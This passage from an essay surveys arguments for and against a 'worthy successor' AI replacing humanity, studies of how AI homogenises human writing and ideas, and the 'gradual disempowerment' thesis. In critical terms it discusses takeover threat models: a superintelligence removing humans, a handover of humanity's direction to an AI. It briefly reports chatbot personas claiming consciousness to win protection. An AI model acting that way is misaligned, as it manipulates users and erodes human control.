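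Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher who runs a podcast called The Trajectory, defines a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. His two main criteria are that the successor must be conscious and that it must be able to keep creating itself and developing new powers, which he calls autopoiesis. At a symposium he organised in 2025, he described consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that happens to carry it. If AI could carry the flame further and experience kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he thinks we should let it.

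On this view, moral value depends on consciousness, and complexity matters because more complex minds might have better experiences. This deals with the Disneyland problem in principle, but nobody has a reliable test for consciousness, and a language model trained on human writing can describe an inner life whether or not it has one. Faggella opposes a race to build the successor because he expects a race to produce an unworthy one. His torch metaphor also doesn't justify replacing humanity, since one torch can light another without going out. He would need to show that there aren't enough resources for both humanity and its successor.

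The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach gives complexity a more modest role, as a means to persistence. In an interview with Faggella titled *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, he treats life as a contest with entropy, in which organisms build complexity to keep going and the better agents are those that play longer games. Persistence alone is an odd moral ideal, because cyanobacteria have persisted for more than two billion years.

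Bach's view becomes more attractive if playing a long game also makes agents behave better, and game theory gives this some support. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and after each meeting there is a probability δ of another. Each scores 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both cheat, while a lone cheat scores 5. If the victim never cooperates again, cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating whenever δ is at least 0.5. An agent that expects a long game therefore has good reason to be honest with its equals. That reason disappears if the other player can't retaliate, and a superintelligence might be able to remove us from the game at the first meeting.

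Defenders of a successor sometimes avoid these questions by trusting its taste. The podcaster Liron Shapira and a writer called Lumpenspace debated, among other topics, the idea that a successor won't turn everything into paperclips because paperclips are boring. Lumpenspace denied at the start that intelligence tends towards morality. But a mind that finds paperclips boring already has one of the human values that Yudkowsky thought designers might leave out.

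### Wolfram and Yudkowsky on what would be lost

The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram doubts that a successor could be more complex than what already exists. In *Computation and the Future of the Human Condition*, he explains his principle of computational equivalence. He claims that, beyond a very low threshold, all programs whose behavior isn't obviously simple perform computations of exactly the same sophistication.

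Rule 110 shows why someone might believe this. It is an endless row of black and white cells, in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation that a laptop can. Wolfram's principle extends this to nearly everything that isn't obviously simple. It is a conjecture about what a system can compute in principle. A chess program running on Rule 110 would take impractically long to make a move. So the principle doesn't imply that a thunderstorm can steer the world as well as a person, or that a superintelligence would be harmless.

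In an interview on Faggella's podcast, *The Trajectory*, Stephen Wolfram argued that weather systems and geological processes may compute in ways as sophisticated as the human mind. If so, the growth claim is false on this measure, because the universe reached the maximum long before there was life. This would remove both an argument for replacing humanity and an argument for keeping it, since neither humans nor the most intricate machine civilisation would be more sophisticated than the clouds over an empty Earth.

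Yudkowsky put the problem to Wolfram in November 2024 on MLST's podcast *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk*. *Theories With Mentalistic Atoms Are As Validly Called Theories*, a LessWrong post about the conversation, quotes an AI-generated transcript. Yudkowsky said that the universe gets "a little darker" whenever somebody is shot or dies of old age, even though the atoms carry on as before. Wolfram replied, "Viscerally, I agree with you", but said he had a hard time with the idea scientifically. It sounded to him like a spiritual statement about something sacred in human beings. He said that ethics is about how humans feel, and that he could imagine people who felt the planet mattered more than its humans. He didn't think there was an abstract way to work out what should happen.

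Yudkowsky and Wolfram disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky also thinks that the standard by which paperclips are worthless exists only in human brains. He can grant that no instrument would detect the darkness and still say that people should prevent it. And if there is no abstract answer, as Wolfram holds, there is no abstract reason to step aside for a successor. The LessWrong post argues that statements about minds and values can be objectively true even though nobody can test them in a laboratory. A commenter replied more simply that voters already have preferences about whether to live, so a government can act on them without first solving ethics.

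Wolfram explains more clearly in other writings what would be lost. Wolfram (2016), in *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, says that a box on a desk could think as well as any brain and still lack our goals and purposes, which come from our particular biology, psychology and cultural history. Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, similarly says that an untrained neural network would produce text of some kind, but people find ChatGPT's output meaningful only because it has learned from what humans wrote. On his account, then, if people and their records vanished, the universe would compute as richly as before, but one particular history would have ended. His measure doesn't capture this failure of retention. Whether the loss matters depends on whether there is reason to care about particular things.

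### Reasons to keep what exists

G. A. Cohen, a socialist who taught political philosophy at Oxford, argued that there is. His essay *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011) opens with a joke about All Souls, his college. Asked how many fellows it takes to change a light bulb, a fellow replies in horror, "Change?" Cohen then describes a pencil eraser he had used since he became a lecturer, which was now much smaller and no longer square. He would hate to lose it, even if someone gave him a new one or a copy with the same worn shape.

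The eraser mattered to Cohen because of its history with him. He thought people also value things they have no personal connection to, as the particular valuable things they are. Someone who cared only about the total amount of beauty would let a museum pulp a good painting if the pulp could be used to make a slightly better one. On Cohen's view, the museum has a reason to refuse, because the first painting already exists and is worth keeping.

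Cohen's conservatism permits a good deal of change. A large enough improvement can outweigh the reason to keep a valuable thing, and he did not extend that reason to injustice, which isn't valuable. A robot with his outlook would have no reason to preserve a slum just because it had lasted. The view can be written as a threshold, though Cohen gave no such formula. If a replacement is better by an amount g, someone who maximises value replaces the old thing whenever g is above zero, while a conservative waits until g exceeds some positive amount b. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes the view will protect humanity, because a superintelligence might be able to offer a replacement so good that g exceeds any reasonable b.

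In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks how people would react if they knew an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after their own deaths. In a second case, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone becomes infertile and humanity dies out without anyone dying early. He expects many activities would seem pointless, including cancer research and a lot of art and scholarship. If he is right, people depend on the existence of future strangers much more than they realise.

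This is a conjecture about psychology, and an AI successor would complicate it. A mathematician might be content for machines to finish her proof, but a cancer researcher would have no patients, and people who teach their grandchildren a language would have nobody to teach. So Scheffler's argument would count against some successors more than others, depending on which human projects they continued.

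In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), Johann Frick argues that humanity is valuable for its own sake and that the right response to this value is to help humanity survive, which is different from creating as many happy people as possible. This gives us a reason to avoid extinction without implying that couples have a duty to have children. It also means that a billion happy machines wouldn't automatically make up for the loss of humanity, just as a thousand new species of beetle wouldn't make up for the loss of the tiger.

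Bernard Williams defended loyalty to our own species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise, benevolent and fair-minded aliens who conclude that the world would be better off without us or with us under their management. Williams thought the proper question for any humans who found their case convincing was "Which side are you on?" He denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans could be unimportant, so nobody could appeal to that point of view against us.

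### The impartial reply

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, thought that morality does require something like the point of view of the universe. From that point of view, one person's good counts as much as another's, and it is hard to see why a person's good should count for more than an equally conscious machine's. Peter Singer made the charge of speciesism famous by arguing that species, like race, is no reason in itself to give less weight to someone's interests. If asking "which side are you on?" could justify favoring humans, a racist could use the same question to justify favoring his own race.

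Page's charge is strongest once digital minds exist and can suffer. Ignoring them because they run on silicon would then be a serious wrong. But nobody wrongs a merely possible mind by declining to build it. The charge therefore gives us a reason to treat digital minds well, but much less reason to create them to replace us.

For someone who wants as much wellbeing as possible, humans are one way of turning resources into wellbeing, and a successor might do it better. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), Carl Shulman and Bostrom considered "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that would get far more wellbeing than people do from the same resources, and compared three ways of dividing all resources between them and humans.

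| Share for humans | Share for digital minds | By a view that adds up wellbeing | By ordinary human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Far from the best | The best |
| 0% | 100% | The best | Far from the best |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps 90% as good as the best, or more |

*Based on Shulman and Bostrom's comparison, which assumes that digital minds create enormous wealth.*

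Keeping humanity sacrifices almost no value on the impartial view in this comparison, so that view gives little support for replacing us while there is room elsewhere. Sparing Earth's sunlight would sacrifice even less than the 0.01 per cent in the table. This also helps Cohen's argument, because b is weighed only against what a successor could gain from our small share, which is much less than the value of a whole galactic civilisation. But a strict maximiser would still take the last 0.01 per cent, and neither argument protects us from an AI that accepts neither view.

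### A successor that is better by human standards

Suppose a successor is kinder, wiser and happier than we are, and loves music. Suppose also that nobody dies early, and that people choose to have fewer children each generation until no humans are left. This removes most of the usual objections to replacing humanity, including the objection that it would require murder.

A utilitarian would welcome humanity's replacement if it produced more wellbeing, and presumably Faggella would too. Yudkowsky would also welcome a galaxy of strange beings, so he disagrees with successionists mostly about whether replacement would produce one, and about the people who would die in the process. Cohen and Frick could agree that the successors were better and still count the end of humanity as a loss. Williams would probably ask what "better by human standards" meant, since human standards include some loyalty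 to other humans.

It may also be hard to say whether such a change is a replacement. All Souls dates from 1438 and has since changed almost everything, including who may join. English speakers can't read Old English without lessons, yet no generation gave up its language. If people changed themselves a little at a time and each generation chose the next step, the result could be as strange as any machine and still continue a living culture that directs itself. Cohen's view is compatible with this in principle, though he thought some things should be accepted as they are. Kurzweil's merger would continue the culture in this way only if the human part kept making the choices.

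We are also unlikely to get the clean version. We can check whether an AI is kind in ordinary conversation, but Carlsmith's argument from extreme optimisation is a reason to worry about what it would do if it controlled a galaxy. Kulveit accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then acting as if they had shown that whatever form arrives by default will be good. He thinks individuals and societies could become much wiser, and that any decision to hand over to a successor should wait until they have. A successionist who was willing to wait a very long time could accept all of these points.

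### The dispute over motives and labels

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, spends most of his essay on why successionism spreads. He thinks people who work on AI live with several uncomfortable beliefs at once. They know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic, they are helping to build it, and they want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve over becoming obsolete and fear being on the wrong side of history. An ideology that makes the end of humanity seem heroic or inevitable relieves all of this, so Kulveit expects people to keep inventing such ideologies until one catches on. He says they can draw on existing contempt for human beings, the fight against racism, and the fascist celebration of strength. He adds that chatbots can now spread these ideas themselves, since a persona that claims to be conscious may win people's protection.

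A commenter objected that it is bad form to explain away opponents' beliefs before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. He would have preferred three separate posts, on how ideologies spread, why successionism is wrong, and why it spreads. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of doom, and that readers tend to find the theory confusing without an example, but he accepted that he could have used several examples. The criticism is fair, because Kulveit's explanation would work equally well for a true belief that happened to be comforting. He does say that he isn't testing whether successionism is true, and an appendix lists some arguments against it. He also doesn't measure the discomfort or how many people have resolved it this way.

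Samuel attended Faggella's invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025, along with people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, a biologist said that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution, although only a select group would make the transition. A researcher at a major AI company said it was fine if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on. In the terms used here, he was content with a stored record. That record would be incomplete, since many languages have hardly any written text.

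Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to ourselves. This argument, which is close to Williams's, entitles people to prefer their own survival, but it doesn't show that a conscious successor's life would be worthless, because the successor would presumably be valuable to itself. Samuel also finds most defences of humanity inadequate. Pope Leo has urged people to "remain profoundly human", but farming changed human jaws long before AI, so she wants a humanism that specifies which changes to accept.

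In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, complains that Samuel and the statistician Olle Häggström define the category too narrowly. Torres sees successionism as one branch of a wider "pro-extinctionism". Successionists want to build new beings that displace us, like an invasive species on an island. Many others in the industry want to become posthuman themselves, by enhancing their bodies or uploading their minds, and some strongly oppose building a separate successor. Torres distinguishes the view that posthumans should replace us from the view that ordinary humans would live alongside them, but thinks coexistence would soon collapse because posthumans would regard us as useless consumers of scarce resources.

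Torres is right that someone can reject AI successors and still favour a future without ordinary humans. But their case against coexistence is a prediction about how posthumans would behave, and it faces the same objections as Soares's prediction about superintelligence, including Christiano's point about how little kindness would be enough. If the prediction is correct, people who hope for coexistence are mistaken, but that doesn't make them supporters of extinction. Torres concedes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would probably never say in public that our species should die out. The broad label also obscures how much different successors would retain. An uploaded person might keep her memories and friendships, if uploading works, while a machine built from scratch would keep only what somebody taught it.

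It is unclear how many people hold any of these views. Samuel says successionism is no longer fringe, but guests at a symposium on worthy successors are a poor sample of AI researchers. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier is well placed to observe AI researchers, though his is only one account. In a 2025 press article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he says they regularly discuss such ideas when they meet, including the idea that having children biases people towards humanity.

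There is better evidence about the public, although it doesn't concern AI successors directly. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against unsafe AI, 64 per cent said that companies should never develop superhuman AI, or should wait until it had been shown to be safe and controllable. For *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States about catastrophes that kill everyone or nearly everyone. Most participants wanted to prevent extinction but, thinking mainly of the deaths, didn't see it as uniquely bad compared with a disaster from which humanity could recover. More participants saw it as uniquely bad when the researchers described a case with less direct harm or prompted them to consider the long-term consequences. An attachment to humanity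 like the one Frick describes may therefore be common, but many people seem to overlook it when they are thinking about deaths.

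## 2023 to 2026: what current AI does to human culture

Hundreds of millions of people now write, draw and look things up with AI, so researchers can measure some of its effects on human culture. The results show how readily people hand cultural work to machines, and what changes when they do. They bear only indirectly on superintelligence, because today's chatbots mostly do what users ask, whereas a superintelligence with its own goals might treat culture differently.

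*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) compares culture to an evolving population. Culture has variation (different songs, recipes and ideas), transmission (people pass them on, with some losses) and selection (people adopt some and drop others). AI affects all three. An image generator adds variation when it draws an armchair shaped like an avocado, a chatbot transmits an old proof when it explains it, and a streaming service selects when it picks the next song. These effects can work against each other. For example, a chatbot might be able to supply more old recipes than any cook knows, but still lead everyone to make the same three.

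### Suggestions that make writers more alike

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 people in India and 58 in the United States to write four short pieces in English. Three were about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for leave. GPT-4o suggested up to ten words at a time to 65 of the writers as they typed. Its first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas.

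Indian and American pieces on the same topic had an average similarity of 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it, on a measure of meaning where identical texts score 1. A simple program that guessed each writer's country was right 90.6 per cent of the time without AI and 83.5 per cent with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, compared with about 55 per cent for guessing "India" every time. With AI, the Indian writers moved towards the Americans' usual style more than the Americans moved towards theirs. One Indian writer without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali, while another who had AI wrote mostly about lights, sweets and family gatherings.

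The Indian writers' vocabulary also became more varied with AI and reached the American level, so measuring only the variety of words would have shown a gain.

The study was small, and its similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of essays by 118 people as if the pairs were independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. There is little evidence that AI changed the subjects writers chose. About 14 per cent of the Indian writers with AI chose Christmas, compared with 12.5 per cent of those without it.

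### Do all the models give the same answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that using several models would do little to prevent this convergence, because different models give similar answers. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from each of more than 70 language models. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, at 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

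Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that two answers to the same prompt will look similar even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic and a format. They found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 for similarity. The original answers did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare with, and "time is a river" is an old and popular metaphor. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the answers more varied just by changing the prompt, and they leave open whether the hivemind exists.

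Other studies do compare AI with people. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five sets of ideas and finds that AI's ideas were more alike than people's by 0.09 on a similar scale. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old. But in a test described below, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitated each of several hundred writers, and its imitations had only about three quarters of the writers' diversity.

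### What happens as more people use the same AI

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, examine how diversity depends on the number of people using an AI. They define a group's diversity as the average difference between two pieces of work picked at random from it. If a fraction x of people use the AI, then

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × D

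where H is the average difference between two pieces made without AI, A is the difference between two made with it, and D is the difference between one of each. The terms correspond to the chances of picking two people who work alone, two who use AI, or one of each. Suppose H is 0.6 and A is 0.2.

| Share of people using the AI | Diversity if D = 0.6 | Diversity if D = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
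| 25% | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 75% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

*Made-up values in the formula from Nguyen and colleagues.*

The first users of AI reduce variety only a little, and they can even increase it if the AI's work is unlike what people produce. Most of the loss comes later, when nearly everyone uses AI. An early study could therefore find an increase in variety even if wider use would later reduce it.

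In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for odd events, such as stars vanishing one by one from the sky. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. Three answers from the AI all involved a sheet or wave of dark matter. The researchers collected 50 answers per task for each way of working. As the share of people using the AI rose, average quality went up and diversity went down. Diversity fell most steeply when people copied the AI's answers, and less when they edited its draft or wrote the first draft themselves. The loss was also smaller when people interacted more closely with the AI, and when the AI mixed several models and personas.

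In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) compared what happens when people hand different parts of a creative task to a language model. They asked 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, to invent metaphors for experiences such as a boring class. Some worked alone, some saw five metaphors from GPT-4o first, and some invented their own metaphor and had the model help explain it.

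| Condition | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI helps with the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |

*Average similarity of each metaphor to the rest of its group, from Dong and Yakura. Higher means more alike.*

Metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not detectably when people thought of their own. The explanations still converged on a common style. The non-native speakers' extra variety seemed to disappear when AI supplied the ideas, although the test for whether AI changed the gap between native and non-native speakers wasn't significant.

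Independent raters found the metaphors more apt and better explained when AI had supplied the ideas, so each writer had a reason to use AI in the way that made the group's writing less varied. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested whether other rewards would change this. In two trials, with 200 and 400 people, they paid some participants for originality and others for technical quality. Among those using AI, the people paid for originality wrote more varied texts and copied less from the model. The difference was significant only in the larger trial, and their texts were still less varied than those of people who wrote without AI.

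Some mixed groups of people and AIs do better over time. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with a creative task. AI agents began ahead of people but lost variety over time. Mixed groups began lower, gradually improved, and reached a balance between performance and variety.

### Published writing

Short tasks for paid strangers may not reflect what happens when people write something they care about. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from a leading conference on human-computer interaction between 1982 and 2026, and found no lasting convergence. Vocabulary became more varied. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT came out, but the amount was back to its historical level by 2026. Words typical of AI writing peaked around 2024 and then faded. The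 researchers who write these papers compete to publish something new, so they may resemble the people whom Jo and Raghavan paid for originality.

Other evidence points the opposite way. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that traces of writers' native languages in English research abstracts have weakened since language models came into wide use. The traces faded further when a single model rewrote every abstract, though most authors would not let a model do that much. The two findings are compatible, since a field's vocabulary can grow while its members' writing, like that of the Indian writers, reveals less about where they come from.

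Models also learn from text that earlier models helped to write. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes this loop with a mathematical model. In it, linguistic diversity can fall very low when writers share one AI, but it can survive if they care enough about their own style or the AI adapts to each of them. Nobody has yet measured which of these is happening across a whole language.

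### Machine discoveries that people kept

AI can also add something lasting to human culture. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, partly with moves no expert would have expected. According to *Machine Culture*, the quality of professional play had barely improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose suddenly. Players copied some of the machine's moves, but also began to play moves unlike either the machine's or earlier professionals'.

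*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such discoveries last. The 1,155 participants chose ten moves through a network, and each move could lose up to 50 points or win up to 400. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the biggest prizes, which people are reluctant to do. The players formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight. In half of them, three members of the first generation were machines that had already learned the strategy. Players in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and picked one to learn from, without knowing which were machines.

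In the populations without machines, only one person out of 600 discovered the strategy. People were still using it in the last generation in 9 of the 15 populations that began with machines, but it died out in the other six. In each later generation of the mixed populations, about 30 to 50 per cent of people could describe the strategy in words, so many understood what they were doing.

A machine's discovery had therefore become part of a culture that people could carry on by themselves. Within the game, though, it replaced what came before. By the last generation, every player's chain of teachers in the mixed populations began with a machine. Little was lost, because the human strategy scored worse.

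Brinkmann and colleagues think people will keep a machine's discovery if it is hard for them to find, easy for them to learn and clearly better than what they had. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't meet the second condition, because biologists use its predictions but haven't learned to make them themselves. Nobody can score a lullaby or a dialect in points, so the third condition makes the experiment a poor guide to most of culture.

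### Burnt scrolls and endangered languages

AI has also helped people recover things they had nearly lost. When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned the scrolls in a Herculaneum library into lumps of charcoal that fall apart if anyone tries to unroll them. In a contest called the Vesuvius Challenge, three students trained a model to detect traces of ink in X-ray scans of an unopened scroll. By early 2024 they had revealed more than 2,000 letters of a Greek philosophical work on pleasure, about 5 per cent of the scroll. The scroll is a stored record whose letters had survived, and the model made them readable.

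Damaged inscriptions are harder to recover because some of the letters no longer exist. In *Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (2022), Yannis Assael and colleagues hid parts of known Greek inscriptions and had historians and a model called Ithaca fill the gaps. Historians were right 25 per cent of the time, Ithaca 62 per cent, and historians using Ithaca 72 per cent. The restored record is still partly a reconstruction. Because Ithaca learned from other inscriptions, it will tend to fill gaps with common phrases, and could make an unusual text look more ordinary than it was.

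AI can help make records of living languages more useful. Kalamang, a language of Indonesian Papua, has fewer than 200 speakers and hardly any text online. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some example sentences. The best model translated passably, but not as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. A model like this could help a learner, but if everyone stopped speaking Kalamang, it would preserve a record of the language and not a community of speakers.

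Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, comes closest to supporting a living culture that directs itself. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences aloud, and collected more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. It used the recordings to build software that transcribes Māori, and refused to sell them to an outside company. Māori speakers decide what the software is for. As with the revival of Myaamia, the technology helps preserve the language because a community wants to keep speaking it.

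### Gradual disempowerment

In these cases people still choose what to make, learn and keep. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose that choice without any AI seizing power. It says economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without human work and thought. That dependence means they have to keep people alive, educated and at least somewhat willing.

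In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60 per cent of national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence over what companies make. Similarly, a state funded by taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. In Bostrom's 2004 scenario, competition also pushed out what people value, but the competitors were uploaded minds.

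For culture, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Until recently, every story, belief and custom needed people to make it, remember it and pass it on. A culture that harmed its members too much lost its carriers. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, once had several thousand members and now have only a handful.
2. AI can produce stories, music and even companionship more cheaply, so companies that employ people to do this come under pressure to employ fewer.
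3. AI systems increasingly choose what people see, and they learn from one another's output. An idea can then spread because machines repeat it or because it holds people's attention, whether or not it does people any good.
4. Culture no longer depends on people doing well, so it can drift away from what they need, and perhaps change faster than they can judge the changes.
5. A changed culture affects how people vote and what they buy. This weakens their hold on the state and the economy, which in turn have more power to shape culture.

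The first three steps have some support. Dong and Yakura found that people can benefit individually from using AI in ways that narrow the group's range of ideas, and recommendation systems already select much of what people watch. The fourth step is much more speculative, because every culture so far has depended on people to carry it on. The closest comparison may be with states that depend on oil revenue. Political scientists such as Michael Ross have argued that these states tend to tax their citizens less and be less accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are already strong may survive.

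### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) thinks the argument leaves out most of what societies do when threatened. He says Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, while people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He thinks the expectation of powerful AI might provoke a social upheaval before the AI arrives, which he calls a social singularity. He compares this to a bank run, in which the expectation that a bank will fail is enough to make it fail. Events could then branch, reverse or jump instead of moving steadily in one direction.

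Some workers have already resisted AI. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that stops studios from making them use it. But the strike worked because the studios still needed writers. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes and boycotts among the ways people steer an economy, and expect AI to weaken both. They also expect companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of the money on influencing politics and public opinion. So Jedlička is right that a smooth decline is unlikely, but his objection is strongest while companies still need people's work and spending. A violent conflict could also leave people worse off.

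Someone could also object that if each AI faithfully served its owner, people would stay in charge through their AIs, which could warn them if they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making individual systems obedient isn't enough, because an owner who holds back for everyone's sake will lose to one who doesn't. This is the coordination problem again, and it is serious, though governments have limited ruinous competition before, for example by banning child labour. The objection also doesn't cover people who own no AI.

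### Surviving without being in charge

Gradual disempowerment needn't kill anyone. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people can't afford food and land because machines outbid them, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but no longer decide much. They consider both catastrophic, but not everyone will agree about the second, since many people would accept less influence in exchange for health and prosperity.

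Some people even hope for something like it. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, who had recently moved to San Francisco, reports in *Handing over humanity* (2026) that people there often discuss a "handover", in which humanity survives but lets an AI direct its future, as one of the better outcomes. She reads Scott Alexander as willing to tell an AI to "arrange the world as you see fit" once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned. She asks how anyone could be sure of such an AI, what democracy would mean afterwards and when most of humanity would have agreed to this. Even if the AI did as it was told and people liked the result, they would still be a managed population. They might still sing old songs and speak thousands of languages, like people in a well-kept village where outsiders choose what the school teaches.

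An AI could also use its power to protect people's freedom to run their own affairs, which is roughly what Yudkowsky imagined in 2008. The difference is hard to see from outside, because contented people might make the same choices either way. The difference would become visible when people wanted something the AI thought unwise. A right to overrule the AI would help only if they could still do the work themselves. If too few people practised medicine, law or engineering for those skills to survive, as in Henrich's model, people could keep the right but be unable to use it.
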